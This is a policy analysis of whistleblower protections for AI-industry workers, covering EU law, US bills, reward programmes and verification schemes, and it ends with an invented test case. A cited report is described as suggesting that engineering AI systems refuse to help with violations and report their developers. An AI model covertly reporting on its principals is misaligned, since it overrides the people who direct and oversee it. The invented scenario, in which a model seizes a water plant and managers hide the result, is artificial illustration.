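A single sentence, Article 87 of the AI Act, connects the Act to the Directive. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of the people who report them. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports the European Commission's position that this protection starts on 2 August 2026. Before then, an employee who reported a breach of the AI Act was protected only if the report also fell within a field the Directive already covered, such as product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security.

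AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argued that the Directive already covered the AI Act because the act is a product safety law. That is doubtful. The Directive covers only the product safety laws listed in its annex, and legislators did not amend it when they passed the AI Act, although they had amended it for the Digital Markets Act in 2022. In countries whose whistleblower laws copy the annex, an employer could still argue that national law does not yet protect reports about the AI Act. The employee would answer that the AI Act is an EU regulation, which applies directly in every member state.

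The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the protection began. It does not appear to have changed Article 87 or its starting date. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the postponement of the rules for high-risk AI systems as the most consequential change. For uses such as recruitment, those rules will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, so employees have fewer breaches to report until then.

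The omnibus also added a ban to the AI Act, and employees can report breaches of it. From 2 December 2026, companies may not release systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. An engineer who knows that users can easily get past an image generator's filters could therefore report a breach.

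### What the employer has to do

The Directive requires each member state to pass a law making companies with 50 or more workers run an internal reporting channel. The threshold does not depend on revenue or computing power, so the low-revenue start-up described earlier would need a channel if it had 50 workers in Europe. Because the threshold applies to each legal entity, a large American developer whose European subsidiary employs 40 people may not have to set up a channel there.

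The company, or an outside firm that runs the channel for it, must:

- confirm receipt of a report within seven days;
- appoint an impartial person or department to follow it up;
- tell the reporter what it has done or plans to do, and why, within three months of confirming receipt;
- keep the reporter's identity confidential, unless the reporter consents to its disclosure or the law requires it for an investigation or court case;
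- explain how to report to the authorities instead.

California's SB 53 requires more frequent updates than the Directive does, as well as quarterly reports to directors and a way to report anonymously. The Directive lets each member state decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports. But it requires a company to open its reporting channel to all its workers, while SB 53 allows a developer to limit access to employees responsible for critical safety risks.

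The Directive also protects many people whom the American proposals leave out. It covers job applicants, shareholders, board members, volunteers and people who work for contractors or suppliers, as well as current and former staff. It also protects colleagues and relatives whom the employer might punish for someone else's report. An outside tester who learns through her work that a developer has hidden a test result would very probably qualify, even if the developer does not pay her. If the developer ended a contract with her firm early because of her report, that would count as retaliation against the firm too.

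Retaliation includes dismissal, withheld promotion, a bad reference, blacklisting, damage to someone's reputation and financial loss. A developer that cancelled a former employee's shares because of a protected report would therefore have retaliated. Member states must also penalise companies that obstruct reports or bring vexatious lawsuits against whistleblowers. Most American whistleblower laws do not address such lawsuits. Whistleblowers who knowingly report false information also face penalties.

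Under the Directive, neither a non-disclosure agreement nor trade secret law prevents a protected report, provided the whistleblower reasonably believed that revealing the information was necessary to expose the breach. Workers are not liable for obtaining or copying internal documents unless doing so was a crime in itself, such as hacking. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act leaves open whether workers may copy such documents. Employees cannot sign away their rights under the Directive, and an agreement to arbitrate future disputes cannot limit them.

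### The employer has to explain itself

A worker has to prove less under the Directive than under the contributing-factor test in American law. The worker must show only that they made a protected report and then suffered some harm at work. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds". This presumption has no time limit, unlike the 90-day presumption that Gitau and colleagues want added to the federal bill.

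If this rule had applied to Beiermeister, and her objections to "adult mode" had qualified as a report of a breach, she would not have needed to show any link between those objections and her dismissal. OpenAI would have had to prove that the discrimination complaint justified dismissing her.

American law may be stricter about the employer's explanation, which usually requires clear and convincing evidence. The Directive leaves the standard of proof to national courts. It requires member states to offer temporary relief during a case and full compensation afterwards, but lets them decide how. An engineer's chance of returning to work before judgment therefore depends on the country.

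### When an employee may go public

The Directive protects some disclosures to the press and the public, as the July 2026 amendments would in the United States. An employee can qualify by first reporting to an authority, with or without an internal report, if the authority doesn't take appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. An engineer who reports to an authority on 1 December 2026 would normally have to wait until March 2027, and possibly until June.

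A whistleblower can go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. She can also do so if reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because officials are colluding with the company.

The Directive sets stricter conditions for going public than Koivula and Koch suggest in their guide to whistleblowing under the AI Act. They suggest that a worker may do so after an unsuccessful internal *or* external report. Saunders's hypothetical employee, who hears nothing from the company for 30 days and then talks to a reporter, would lack protection in the EU unless one of the exceptions applied. Fear of retaliation for an internal report does not by itself qualify as an exception, because the employee could still go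 to an authority.

These conditions make it harder for someone to publish trade secrets over an ordinary disagreement. A disclosure must also be necessary, which discourages needless detail. An employee could probably justify saying publicly that a model's safeguards had failed a test, but would struggle to justify publishing the prompts that defeated them.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

In November 2025 the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened its own channel for whistleblowers. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is for people professionally connected to a provider of these models or of another AI system the Office supervises. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes a Commission FAQ that includes former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders and board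 members in this group.

Users can send a report and supporting documents anonymously in any official EU language. They receive a secure inbox where they can answer the Office's further questions, still anonymously. Pingen reports that the Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within 14 whether it can handle the case. It aims to give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. A member of the public without a professional connection can use a separate complaints tool, but not anonymously.

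AIWI says only three staff members receive the reports, and that they need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. It considers the confidentiality rules strong for an EU body but could not verify how they work in practice. AIWI also advised the Office on the channel, so its praise is not fully independent.

The Office can investigate a report about a general-purpose model or refer it to a national authority if it falls outside the Office's remit. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, obtain access to their models and order recalls. If an engineer reports that a company has hidden a dangerous test result, the regulator can therefore ask for the original result and test the model itself, which few of the American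 recipients could do.

The AI Office cannot reinstate a dismissed engineer, who would have to bring a claim under national law. The Directive gives people who report to EU bodies the same protection as those who report to national authorities. Koivula and Koch nevertheless expected the strongest protection to come from reporting to a national authority, which could pass the case to the AI Office.

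People who used the tool in its first eight months may still be at risk. Protection under the Directive depends on whether the whistleblower reasonably believed, when reporting, that the information fell within its scope, and the Commission had announced that reports about the AI Act did not yet qualify automatically. An employee who reported in June 2026 and lost her job in September could find it hard to claim protection, unless her report also concerned something like product safety. Repeating the report after 2 August would have been safer.

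### What the Code of Practice adds

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. Signing it is voluntary. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most advanced models, and METR's *Frontier AI regulations* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, but it must still comply with the AI Act.

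Measure 8.3 of that chapter commits signatories to promoting a "healthy risk culture". Future of Life Institute (2025) quotes two of its examples, telling workers about the company's whistleblower protection policy every year and making it readily available, for instance on a website. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, also lists internal reporting channels that staff use and the company responds to properly. Another of the Code's examples is not retaliating against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most advanced models. This could cover reports of dangers that break no law, which the Directive generally does not cover.

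Because these are examples, a signatory could try to show a healthy culture in another way. It could also put its policy on an internal website, where outsiders cannot check it. Google and xAI signed the chapter in 2025, but AIWI found that neither had published a full whistleblowing policy by the end of that year. The Code gives employees no right to sue, so a worker whose employer broke its commitment could inform the AI Office but would need the Directive or another law to recover lost pay.

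### Dangers that break no EU law

The Directive protects reports of breaches and has no separate category for substantial and specific dangers. This matters less in Europe than in the United States, because many dangers are breaches under the AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks and protect the models against theft and attack. In Bullock and Arnold's example, an employee's company released a model with weak safeguards and misdescribed its test results. The employee would have a good claim if the company had released the model in the EU.

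An employee can also report conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without breaking its wording, or a breach that is very likely to happen. For example, someone who learns that a company plans to skip a required risk assessment can report the plan before the release.

The hardest cases concern models that a company has not released. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether a worker could report a risk that arises only from a company's internal use of a model. An employee who foresaw an incident like the Hugging Face break-in might face the argument that the AI Act did not yet apply. If the model was already on the market, she could point that out. She could also reply that the danger involved a breach of EU rules on network security, which the Directive covers separately.

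The Directive lets member states protect reports on subjects it does not cover. A country could therefore close this gap without waiting for the EU by protecting reports of substantial and specific dangers in its own law, as New York and Illinois have done.

### Differences between countries

All member states had passed laws to implement the Directive by July 2025, according to Koivula and Koch. But a 2024 Commission report found that several needed to improve their laws' coverage and protections against retaliation. Some countries restrict public disclosure more than others, and not all authorities accept anonymous reports. Ireland, where several American developers have their European headquarters, had not yet named an official recipient for reports about AI when Koivula and Koch wrote.

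Those who drafted the Code's safety chapter called for a dedicated channel to the AI Office, and the reporting tool now provides one. Most of the remaining problems are in the national laws that implement the protection, and AIWI's *Whistleblowing and the EU AI Act* makes recommendations for those laws. An employee still has to consult a lawyer in her own country to find out whether a court would protect her.

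### Employees in the United States

The AI Act applies to companies outside the EU that sell AI there, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, but EU whistleblower protection does not cover all of their employees. Koivula and Koch explain that workers are protected only if their professional relationship falls under EU law. In their view, this includes people who work in the EU under a foreign contract and people who work elsewhere under an EU contract. It would not normally include an engineer in San Francisco with a Californian contract, even if she built the model that her company sells in Paris.

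That engineer can use the AI Office's tool, but Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI* warns that the Office could not protect her from retaliation. American law may not help either. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code would not protect a report of a breach of the AI Act alone, because it does not cover foreign law. SB 53 does not list foreign regulators among those who may receive a report. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Congress has not passed, might protect her if she reported a substantial and specific danger, because its text does not expressly exclude foreign regulators.

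AIWI suggests that an American employee may qualify for SEC whistleblower protection if her information shows that the company misled its shareholders. She would have to report to the SEC separately, and Dodd-Frank would protect her only if she did so in writing before her employer retaliated. The EU's tool protects most American employees mainly through anonymity.

Blueprint for Free Speech, which campaigns for whistleblowers, wants other countries to create anonymous channels with enough technical staff, and thinks SB 53 falls short of this. Ganz and Koch cite the Directive's deadlines for responding to whistleblowers and recommend that American agencies adopt deadlines too. Neither change would protect an engineer in San Francisco who writes to regulators in Brussels. California could protect that engineer by adding foreign AI regulators to SB 53's list of recipients and breaches of foreign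 AI laws to the subjects it covers, though developers would probably object that their trade secrets were leaving the country.

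## Should governments create a whistleblower office and pay rewards?

The European AI Office takes reports from insiders but does not pay for them. The SEC in the United States does pay, and people who want a reward scheme for AI usually model it on the SEC's programme. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, propose one office for the whole AI industry that would receive and investigate tips and offer whistleblowers money and protection. They think it could help enforce domestic AI rules, export controls on AI chips, or an international agreement.

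The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would compensate workers only after an employer has punished them, whereas an award programme gives them a reason to risk that punishment.

### Thirty earlier whistleblowers

Beri and Baker found little public data on what leads people to report wrongdoing, so they drew 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one from the Government Accountability Project and one from Wikipedia, excluding cases before 1970. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Almost three-quarters took place in the United States. John Barnett, the Boeing whistleblower, is one of the 30.

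The researchers spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case and filled in 58 fields about the whistleblower, the organisation, the wrongdoing, the report and the person's motives. They used news coverage, academic work and, where they could, interviews. They left a question open when the sources did not settle it, which is why many of their results are ranges. For example, fifteen of the whistleblowers had a postgraduate degree and the education of five more is unknown, so the share with one is between 50% and 67%.

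| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation responsible | At least 90% |
| Had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Made the first report outside the organisation | 50% |
| Made the last report outside the organisation | At least 83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
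| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Suffered damage to their career | 43–57% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

Many of the 30 people had more than one motive. Money may have been the sole motive for only one of them, Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's fraud but did not work for Madoff. At least 14 of the 30 faced social pressure to stay quiet, at least 13 feared retaliation, and at least 12 doubted that anyone would act on what they said.

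Half the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside the organisation, but most eventually reported to someone outside it. Many employers therefore had a chance to deal with the problem before an outsider heard of it.

### People who stayed silent

Everyone in the sample reported something, and every case became well known. Because the sample includes nobody who saw the same things and kept quiet, it cannot show how people who report differ from those who don't. Thirteen people spoke despite fearing retaliation, but the study cannot show how many others that fear stopped. The high share of moral motives also does not prove that conscience makes people report, because their silent colleagues may have been just as troubled. Beri and Baker recorded what they could find about such colleagues, but the data were too thin to publish.

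Fame also distorts the figures. The paper suggests that anonymous whistleblowers are rare in its sample mainly because a named person makes a better news story. Retaliation may be overrepresented for a similar reason, since a dismissal or a death threat helps make a case newsworthy, and the rate among ordinary whistleblowers could be lower. The sample is also small. Even if the 30 cases were a random sample of all whistleblowers, 17 confirmed cases of retaliation would be consistent with a true rate from about 39% to 73%.

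The finding on moral motives has some outside support. Beri and Baker cite a study of 26 people who sued drug companies under a law that pays successful whistleblowers 15 to 25% of the money recovered. The top three motives they gave were integrity, justice and altruism. People tend to describe their own motives generously, but the result suggests that a possible payment does not attract only those who want money.

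### An office for AI

Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower programme:

1. Pay whistleblowers a large percentage of the sanction, as the SEC does.
2. Set sanctions high enough to cancel out the expected gain from breaking the law.
3. Prohibit retaliation, and ideally enforce the ban proactively.
4. Offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence.
5. Accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform.
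6. Use strong cybersecurity to protect whistleblowers' identities.
7. Give the office enough staff and money to process tips well.
8. Publicise the programme through press releases and mandatory training.
9. Build trust in it, for instance through endorsements by officials and industry leaders.
10. Consider an advice service that helps people decide whether they have reasonable cause to report.

The government would do most of this work. A developer would have to put its staff through the training, answer the office's investigators, and pay more if it broke the law.

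The advice service is one of the more useful ideas, because an engineer often cannot tell whether her worry meets a legal standard such as SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. An adviser who had seen many such reports could help her judge this before she took the risk of reporting. Whistleblowers are also often under great strain, and half of the 26 drug-industry whistleblowers reported stress-related health problems.

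The 30 cases give good reason to worry about retaliation but provide little evidence about rewards, because only four of the 30 people used a legal process that could have paid them. The argument for rewards rests on economic theory, the SEC's record, and the economist Niklas Wallmeier's review of experiments, which found that money makes people more likely to report.

### How much a reward would be worth

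Under the SEC's programme, a person who volunteers original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million can claim between 10% and 30% of the money collected. The agency decides whether to investigate, and the whistleblower cannot sue the company in its place. Beri and Baker report that the programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023.

An award programme can pay whistleblowers only if there are substantive AI rules with penalties for breaking them. Suppose a law requires a safety test, a developer skips it, and an engineer tells the regulator. If the regulator collects a $20 million fine, the engineer receives between $2 million and $6 million. If no law required the test, there would be no fine and she would receive nothing, however dangerous the model was.

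None of the American AI laws and bills described so far provides for rewards. The table shows how much whistleblowers would receive if legislators added rewards at the SEC's percentages.

| Law or bill | Violation | Maximum penalty | 10% award | 30% award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Ignoring a danger that breaks no other law | None | $0 | $0 |
| California's SB 53 | One violation by a large developer | $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 |
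| New York's RAISE Act | One repeat violation | $3 million | $300,000 | $900,000 |
| FRONTIER Act | One violation that lasts 60 days | $60 million | $6 million | $18 million |

An engineer who earns $557,000 a year, the median at Anthropic, and expects to lose two years' pay would be giving up about $1.1 million. A 30% award from SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million for a single violation would be $300,000, little more than a quarter of that loss. Under the SEC's rules she would get nothing, because they allow awards only when sanctions exceed $1 million. If she thought she had a one-in-five chance of an award, the fine would have to be about $18.6 million for the expected value of a 30% share to match her loss.

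Beri and Baker therefore suggest paying AI whistleblowers more than 30%, unless the fines are large enough to make up for a lower percentage. They mention Sam Altman's claim that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. But they would always keep the award below the fine, because if a $10 million fine earned the whistleblower $12 million, an employee and a company could stage a violation together and split the extra $2 million.

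The second recommendation, on the size of sanctions, matters at least as much as the percentage. Suppose a company could earn an extra $50 million by skipping a test to release its model a month early. If it has a 10% chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $500 million to make the violation unprofitable. If whistleblowers raise that chance to 50%, a fine of just over $100 million would be enough. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too low in both cases, although bad publicity and the risk of further penalties might still deter the company.

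### Rewards as part of a licensing system

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) had already linked rewards to new AI rules. It set out approval regulation, under which a company would need a regulator's permission before training a very large model and again before releasing it. Salvador modelled this on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft.

Salvador warned that under this system a company could secretly use an unapproved model internally, and the regulator might never know. He therefore wanted enhanced federal protections and rewards for staff at frontier developers to be in place before approval regulation began. He also wanted to guarantee the Right to Warn letter's first commitment, which would stop companies from using contracts or equity to silence critics. He did not propose a reward percentage or say who would run the programme.

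A licensing system would give whistleblowers much more to report. A developer would have to describe each model before training, estimate what it could do at various stages, and then carry out agreed safety experiments. An employee who knew the company had falsified an estimate could point to a specific document. Congress has not adopted anything this strict, but the FRONTIER Act's duties to publish and follow a safety framework would also give whistleblowers more to report, though on a smaller scale.

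The Under Secretary who would run that Act's reporting channel could also run an award programme. Congress would have to decide how to fund the awards, since state attorneys general would collect some of the penalties and might not want to share them. Congress could open the office first and add rewards later. Beri and Baker favour moving gradually in some circumstances, because a very generous scheme might make companies more hostile to other rules, such as audits.

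### California's privacy rewards bill

In 2026, California considered an award programme for whistleblowers on privacy rather than AI safety. Assembly Member Pilar Schiavo introduced AB 2021 on 17 February, and the California Privacy Protection Agency sponsored it. According to the agency, now known as CalPrivacy (2026), the bill was meant to reward people who report violations of the state's main privacy law and protect them from retaliation. The agency already received about 150 consumer complaints a week but wanted more from people with senior positions or technical knowledge, according to Bloomberg Government's *Privacy Whistleblowers Would Get Awards Under California Bill* (2026).

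A whistleblower would have received between 15% and 33% of the fines or settlement money that CalPrivacy collected because of the report. According to CalMatters' *AB 2021* (2026), some of that money would have gone to other funds first. If $10 million remained, the award would have been between $1.5 million and $3.3 million. Mondaq's *CalPrivacy Supports Bill Providing First-Of-Its-Kind Incentives And Protections For Privacy Whistleblowers* lists the factors the agency would have considered in choosing the percentage, including how significant the information was, how much the whistleblower helped and how well the case went.

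The bill could have applied to AI developers, because they often hold personal data about Californians. An engineer who discovered that her company was still training models on data it was legally required to delete might have qualified. But the bill was limited to privacy violations, so discovering that a model could help build a weapon would not have qualified her.

Mondaq reports that AB 2021 drew on the recommendations of the expert group behind SB 53, whose report had praised whistleblower protections as a source of transparency. SB 53 itself contains no rewards, so California might have paid people who exposed misuse of customer records but not those who exposed catastrophic risks from AI.

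To comply, a company would mainly have had to obey the privacy law that already applied to it, cooperate with CalPrivacy's investigations, and not retaliate against employees, contractors or agents who helped with them. Anyone who suffered such retaliation could have sued for reinstatement and double back pay, according to National Law Review's *The Future of Privacy Enforcement?* (2026). CalPrivacy could also have imposed an additional penalty on the company to cover the whistleblower's legal fees.

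AB 2021 probably did not become law. The last action CalMatters records is the bill's referral to two Assembly committees on 2 March 2026. National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom signed 22 of the 25 major privacy and AI bills that reached him by the end of September. AB 2021 is not among the five measures highlighted in a November summary, Legal 500's *The Privacy Bills That Are Becoming Law In California* (2026). This does not prove that the bill failed, but the summary would probably have included the country's first reward programme for privacy whistleblowers. The two-year session is over, so if the bill did not pass, a legislator would have to introduce a new one.

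### Weak tips and late tips

Employers worry that rewards encourage people to report anything that might earn them money. The SEC's figures show that most tips don't earn an award. According to Beri and Baker, it received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 people. Those awards weren't necessarily for that year's tips, since a case can take years to produce one, but the gap is too wide for timing alone to explain.

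Beri and Baker reply that a false tip does little harm unless the regulator believes it. If regulators fined innocent companies as often as guilty ones, companies would gain nothing by obeying the law. A false tip that an official discards within an hour doesn't weaken that incentive, and the person who sent it earns nothing, because awards come only from money the agency has collected.

An AI whistleblower office would work only if it had enough officials to review its tips. Critics say only 30 to 50 people sift the SEC's tips, which at the 2024 rate means between 500 and 830 tips per person each year. An AI office would receive far fewer tips, since the industry is much smaller, but its staff would need to understand model evaluations as well as law. Investigations also impose costs on innocent companies.

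AB 2021 contained two safeguards against weak reports. Mondaq's *California Proposes Financial Incentive For Data Privacy Violation Whistleblowers* (2026) explains that anyone seeking an award would have needed a lawyer and would have had to declare under penalty of perjury that the information was true to the best of their knowledge. Lawyers who work for a share of the award have little reason to accept a hopeless case or a sound one with a small fine, so requiring a lawyer could leave some honest whistleblowers without a reward.

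In a February article in National Law Review, a law firm objected that AB 2021 would have protected employees from retaliation even when their reports had no merit. That objection concerns the protection, not the rewards. A legislature can pay only for reports that succeed and still protect everyone who reasonably believed what they reported.

Late reports may be a greater danger in AI than weak ones. A whistleblower who receives a percentage of the fine earns more if the violation gets worse. Under the FRONTIER Act, where the penalty can grow by $1 million a day, each day of silence could add $100,000 to $300,000 to an award set at the SEC's rates, while the public remained exposed to the danger. The SEC can reduce an award when the whistleblower has delayed unreasonably, and an AI programme would need a similar rule. The risk that a colleague will report first also discourages waiting.

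Some economists fear that rewards "crowd out" moral motives, so that people who would have reported out of conscience begin to treat a report as a transaction. Wallmeier reviewed the experiments on this and found conflicting evidence. Beri and Baker conclude that the benefits of rewards probably outweigh the drawbacks, which seems reasonable when people would otherwise stay silent. The case for rewards is weaker for staff whose job is already to find violations, and Beri and Baker suggest that people such as auditors might not qualify for the full amount.

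### Going around the company

Rewards might also lead employees to go straight to the government with problems the company could have fixed in a week. A National Law Review article raised this concern about AB 2021, noting that employees could report a company that was already working to comply, and that even the employees responsible for compliance could arguably do so.

The SEC's experience suggests that people still report problems internally when large rewards are available. Most successful whistleblowers in its 2021 data told their employer first. The data cannot show what they would have done without the prospect of a reward.

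The SEC's rules encourage employees to report internally first. An employee who does so has 120 days to take the same information to the SEC, which treats it as received on the day of the internal report. If an engineer told her company on 1 March, she could wait until 29 June and still count as having reported before a colleague who went to the SEC in April. Cooperating with the company's compliance system can also increase the award, and the rules limit when compliance staff and auditors can receive awards.

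But while an employee who uses those 120 days may keep her claim to a reward, Dodd-Frank does not protect her from retaliation until she writes to the SEC. An AI law that copied the 120-day rule should therefore protect internal reports from the first day, as SB 53 and the federal whistleblower bill do.

### Compulsory visits to an outside verifier

Rewards and anonymous websites depend on employees being able to contact the authorities without being watched. A government hiding a violation of an international agreement could prevent this by putting cameras in the workplace and spying on employees' computers. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) look for ways around such surveillance. Mauricio Baker, the lead author, also supervised the study of 30 whistleblowers.

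The report is about agreements between states on AI projects that use thousands of specialised chips for months. It describes six ways to check that a country is keeping its promises. Three rely on hardware, and the other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and espionage.

Under the whistleblower programme, the agreement would require developers to send relevant employees regularly to a nearby building that the outside verifier controls, where they would talk to the verifier in private. Because the visits are compulsory, nobody attracts suspicion by going. Baker and colleagues also offer the option of making every visit the same length, so that a long conversation does not reveal who the whistleblower is.

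The visits would also let employees reveal a violation without knowing that anything is wrong. A developer would have to declare to the verifier how it was using its chips, and an engineer could say whether the declarations about her own work matched what she knew. If the company had declared a small experiment but she had spent three months on a large training run, her answer would reveal the violation.

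A developer would have several duties under this scheme:

- It would have to supply a list of relevant staff. The verifier could check the list against publications and social media, and question people to see whether they knew what their supposed job required.
- It would have to release those staff for visits and accept that it could not listen in.
- It would have to let them compare its declarations with their own knowledge.
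- It would have to accept further investigation if someone reported a discrepancy.

The visits would take little working time. Google's paper on its Gemini models lists 1,254 contributors. If each made a 30-minute visit every three months, the visits would take about 2,500 hours a year, not counting travel, which is a little more than one full-time employee works. For suppliers such as the chipmaker TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees, Baker and colleagues propose visits mainly for the most relevant staff.

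Companies would worry more about their secrets. Baker and colleagues would have both sides agree in advance on the questions the verifier may ask, and would ban employees from handing over models, data or code outside a secure system. Employees could also tell their company if the verifier pressed them for trade secrets. To guard against false accusations, the verifier could pay rewards only for claims it had confirmed independently.

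Equal-length visits hide who spoke, but a company can still suspect the few people who knew about the problem. Investigators could reduce this risk by waiting, or by gathering other evidence before confronting the company. A government could also confine a violation to a few loyal people, and Baker and colleagues accept that it is unclear how well the programme would work against a government that tried this. They add that automation could reduce the number of human witnesses, and suggest that AI systems doing engineering work might have to refuse to help with violations and try to report them. A developer could remove that behaviour, but the people who did so would become potential witnesses.

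A domestic law has less need for a guarded building, because an engineer in San Francisco can usually call a lawyer from home. But it could still be useful to require all staff to take training on whistleblowing, or to spend half an hour a year with an outside adviser, so that managers couldn't identify potential whistleblowers by who attended.

### Dissent inside a government project

A different problem would arise if the US government took over the development of advanced AI, because employees might then want to report the government itself. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how to make such a project safer, without arguing that it should exist.

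She proposes a channel for staff who disagree with a decision on safety grounds. It would have to resolve the dispute, whereas many such channels only pass the complaint on. Her main example is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews technical objections. Ideally, the panelists know the subject and do not manage the person who objected. The AI project's internal audit team could do this work. Employees could stay anonymous by having a surrogate argue their case, and could appeal if the panel's answer did not address their concern.

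This would fill a gap in the Right to Warn letter, which did not say who should decide whether a company had dealt with a concern properly. A private developer could set up the same kind of panel, but it would have to give the panel its test results, let surrogates speak, and accept that the panel might overrule a manager.

Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes a more demanding rule for companies working for the project. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run that seemed to pose an extreme and imminent risk. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the project's board would make the final decision. She recognises that someone could abuse this power to sabotage the project, and offers a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause and get a quick review.

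Federal law already protects contractors' employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks such a danger may be too hard to prove for AI, because experts disagree widely about the risks and when they might appear. She suggests protecting anyone with a "reasonable belief" that a disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophic incident, an idea she takes from Henry Wu's paper *AI Whistleblowers*.

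Most of the laws and bills described earlier also require a reasonable belief, but about a different question. The federal whistleblower bill requires an employee to reasonably believe that a specific danger exists, while Wu's standard requires her to reasonably believe that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. A researcher who thinks a training method has a 2% chance of producing an uncontrollable system in several years might not meet the bill's standard, because the danger is remote and uncertain. She could meet Wu's if she had good grounds to think that a warning would lower that chance to 1%.

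Wu's standard could protect an employee who revealed a lot of secret information for a very small reduction in risk, and in a government project much of that information would be classified. It could also fail to protect someone who reported a real danger to an office with no power to act, since the employer could argue that the report was never likely to reduce the risk. Congress could limit the first problem by protecting such disclosures only when they go to officials with the necessary security clearance, and could avoid the second by adding Wu's standard as an alternative to the existing one.

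## How would the same report be treated under each proposal?

Applying each text to the same facts makes the differences easier to see. The case below is invented, including the company and both people.

An AI developer in San Francisco plans to release a new model in three weeks. The company has annual revenue of $8 billion, trained the model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. In a simulated test with the company's safeguards switched on, the model took control of a city's water-treatment plant and changed the chemical dosing without human help in three of 20 attempts. Managers adjust a filter, do not repeat the test, and leave the result out of the safety report they will publish with the model.

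Ruth, a staff researcher, works on making models run faster and has no safety duties. Owen works for a nonprofit that helped run the test under an unpaid written agreement with the developer. Both warn the manager in charge of the release and then write to California's attorney general. The developer fires Ruth and ends its agreement with the nonprofit. The nonprofit then dismisses Owen, hoping to regain its access.

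The company has not clearly broken any law. The California Legislature's text of SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments by the day it releases the model, and the company has not released this one yet. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models, but this test was about what the model might do after release.

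### The federal bill as introduced

Ruth would probably have a good claim under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which protects employees whatever their job. She would have to show a reasonable belief that the company was failing "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger, because the flaw would not help anyone steal the model and so is not a security vulnerability. The danger is specific, since a test measured it and the release date is fixed. The company would answer that it had adjusted the filter. Her claim would depend heavily on how a court read "appropriately" in the U.S. Senate text, but she could reasonably think an untested fix inadequate.

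Both of Ruth's reports went to people the bill lists. The manager had authority to act, and the state attorney general heads a law enforcement agency, which does not have to be federal under the bill. She could also have written to the US Attorney General or a member of Congress. The company would have no duty to investigate, reply or delay the release. If Ruth won her retaliation case, the company would have to reinstate her and pay her damages and double back pay, but it would not be fined.

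Owen could bring a claim only against his employer, the nonprofit, because the developer does not pay him. The nonprofit would probably owe him double back pay for dismissing him, but the developer whose pressure led to the dismissal would owe him nothing. The bill's ban on indirect retaliation would not help him, because it also applies only to employers.

Owen's warning to the developer's manager would not be protected either. The bill protects internal reports to a supervisor, or to a colleague with authority to act, at the worker's own employer. So an evaluator who finds a problem would be safer telling his own supervisor or a government agency than the company that built the model, even though that company is the natural one to tell.

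### The bill with the July 2026 amendments

The amendments would simplify Ruth's claim. Gitau and colleagues would delete the words about the company's response, so she would need only a reasonable belief that the danger existed. The company could still argue that the new filter had removed the danger, but it would have little evidence for this unless it repeated the test. The amendments would also explicitly add state attorneys general to the list of recipients.

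Because the company fired Ruth within 90 days of her reports, the law would presume that it had retaliated. The company would not have to answer her warning, but it could be fined up to 1% of its revenue, or $80 million, and managers who had knowingly and willfully retaliated could go to prison for up to five years.

Owen would gain even more, because the amendments cover outside testers with access under a written agreement. The developer would count as his employer because its agreement with the nonprofit lets it influence his work. He could go straight to federal court. The developer might argue that it granted access to the nonprofit and not to Owen, and the draft wording does not settle this. A court would probably side with Owen, since the amendment exists to protect people in his position.

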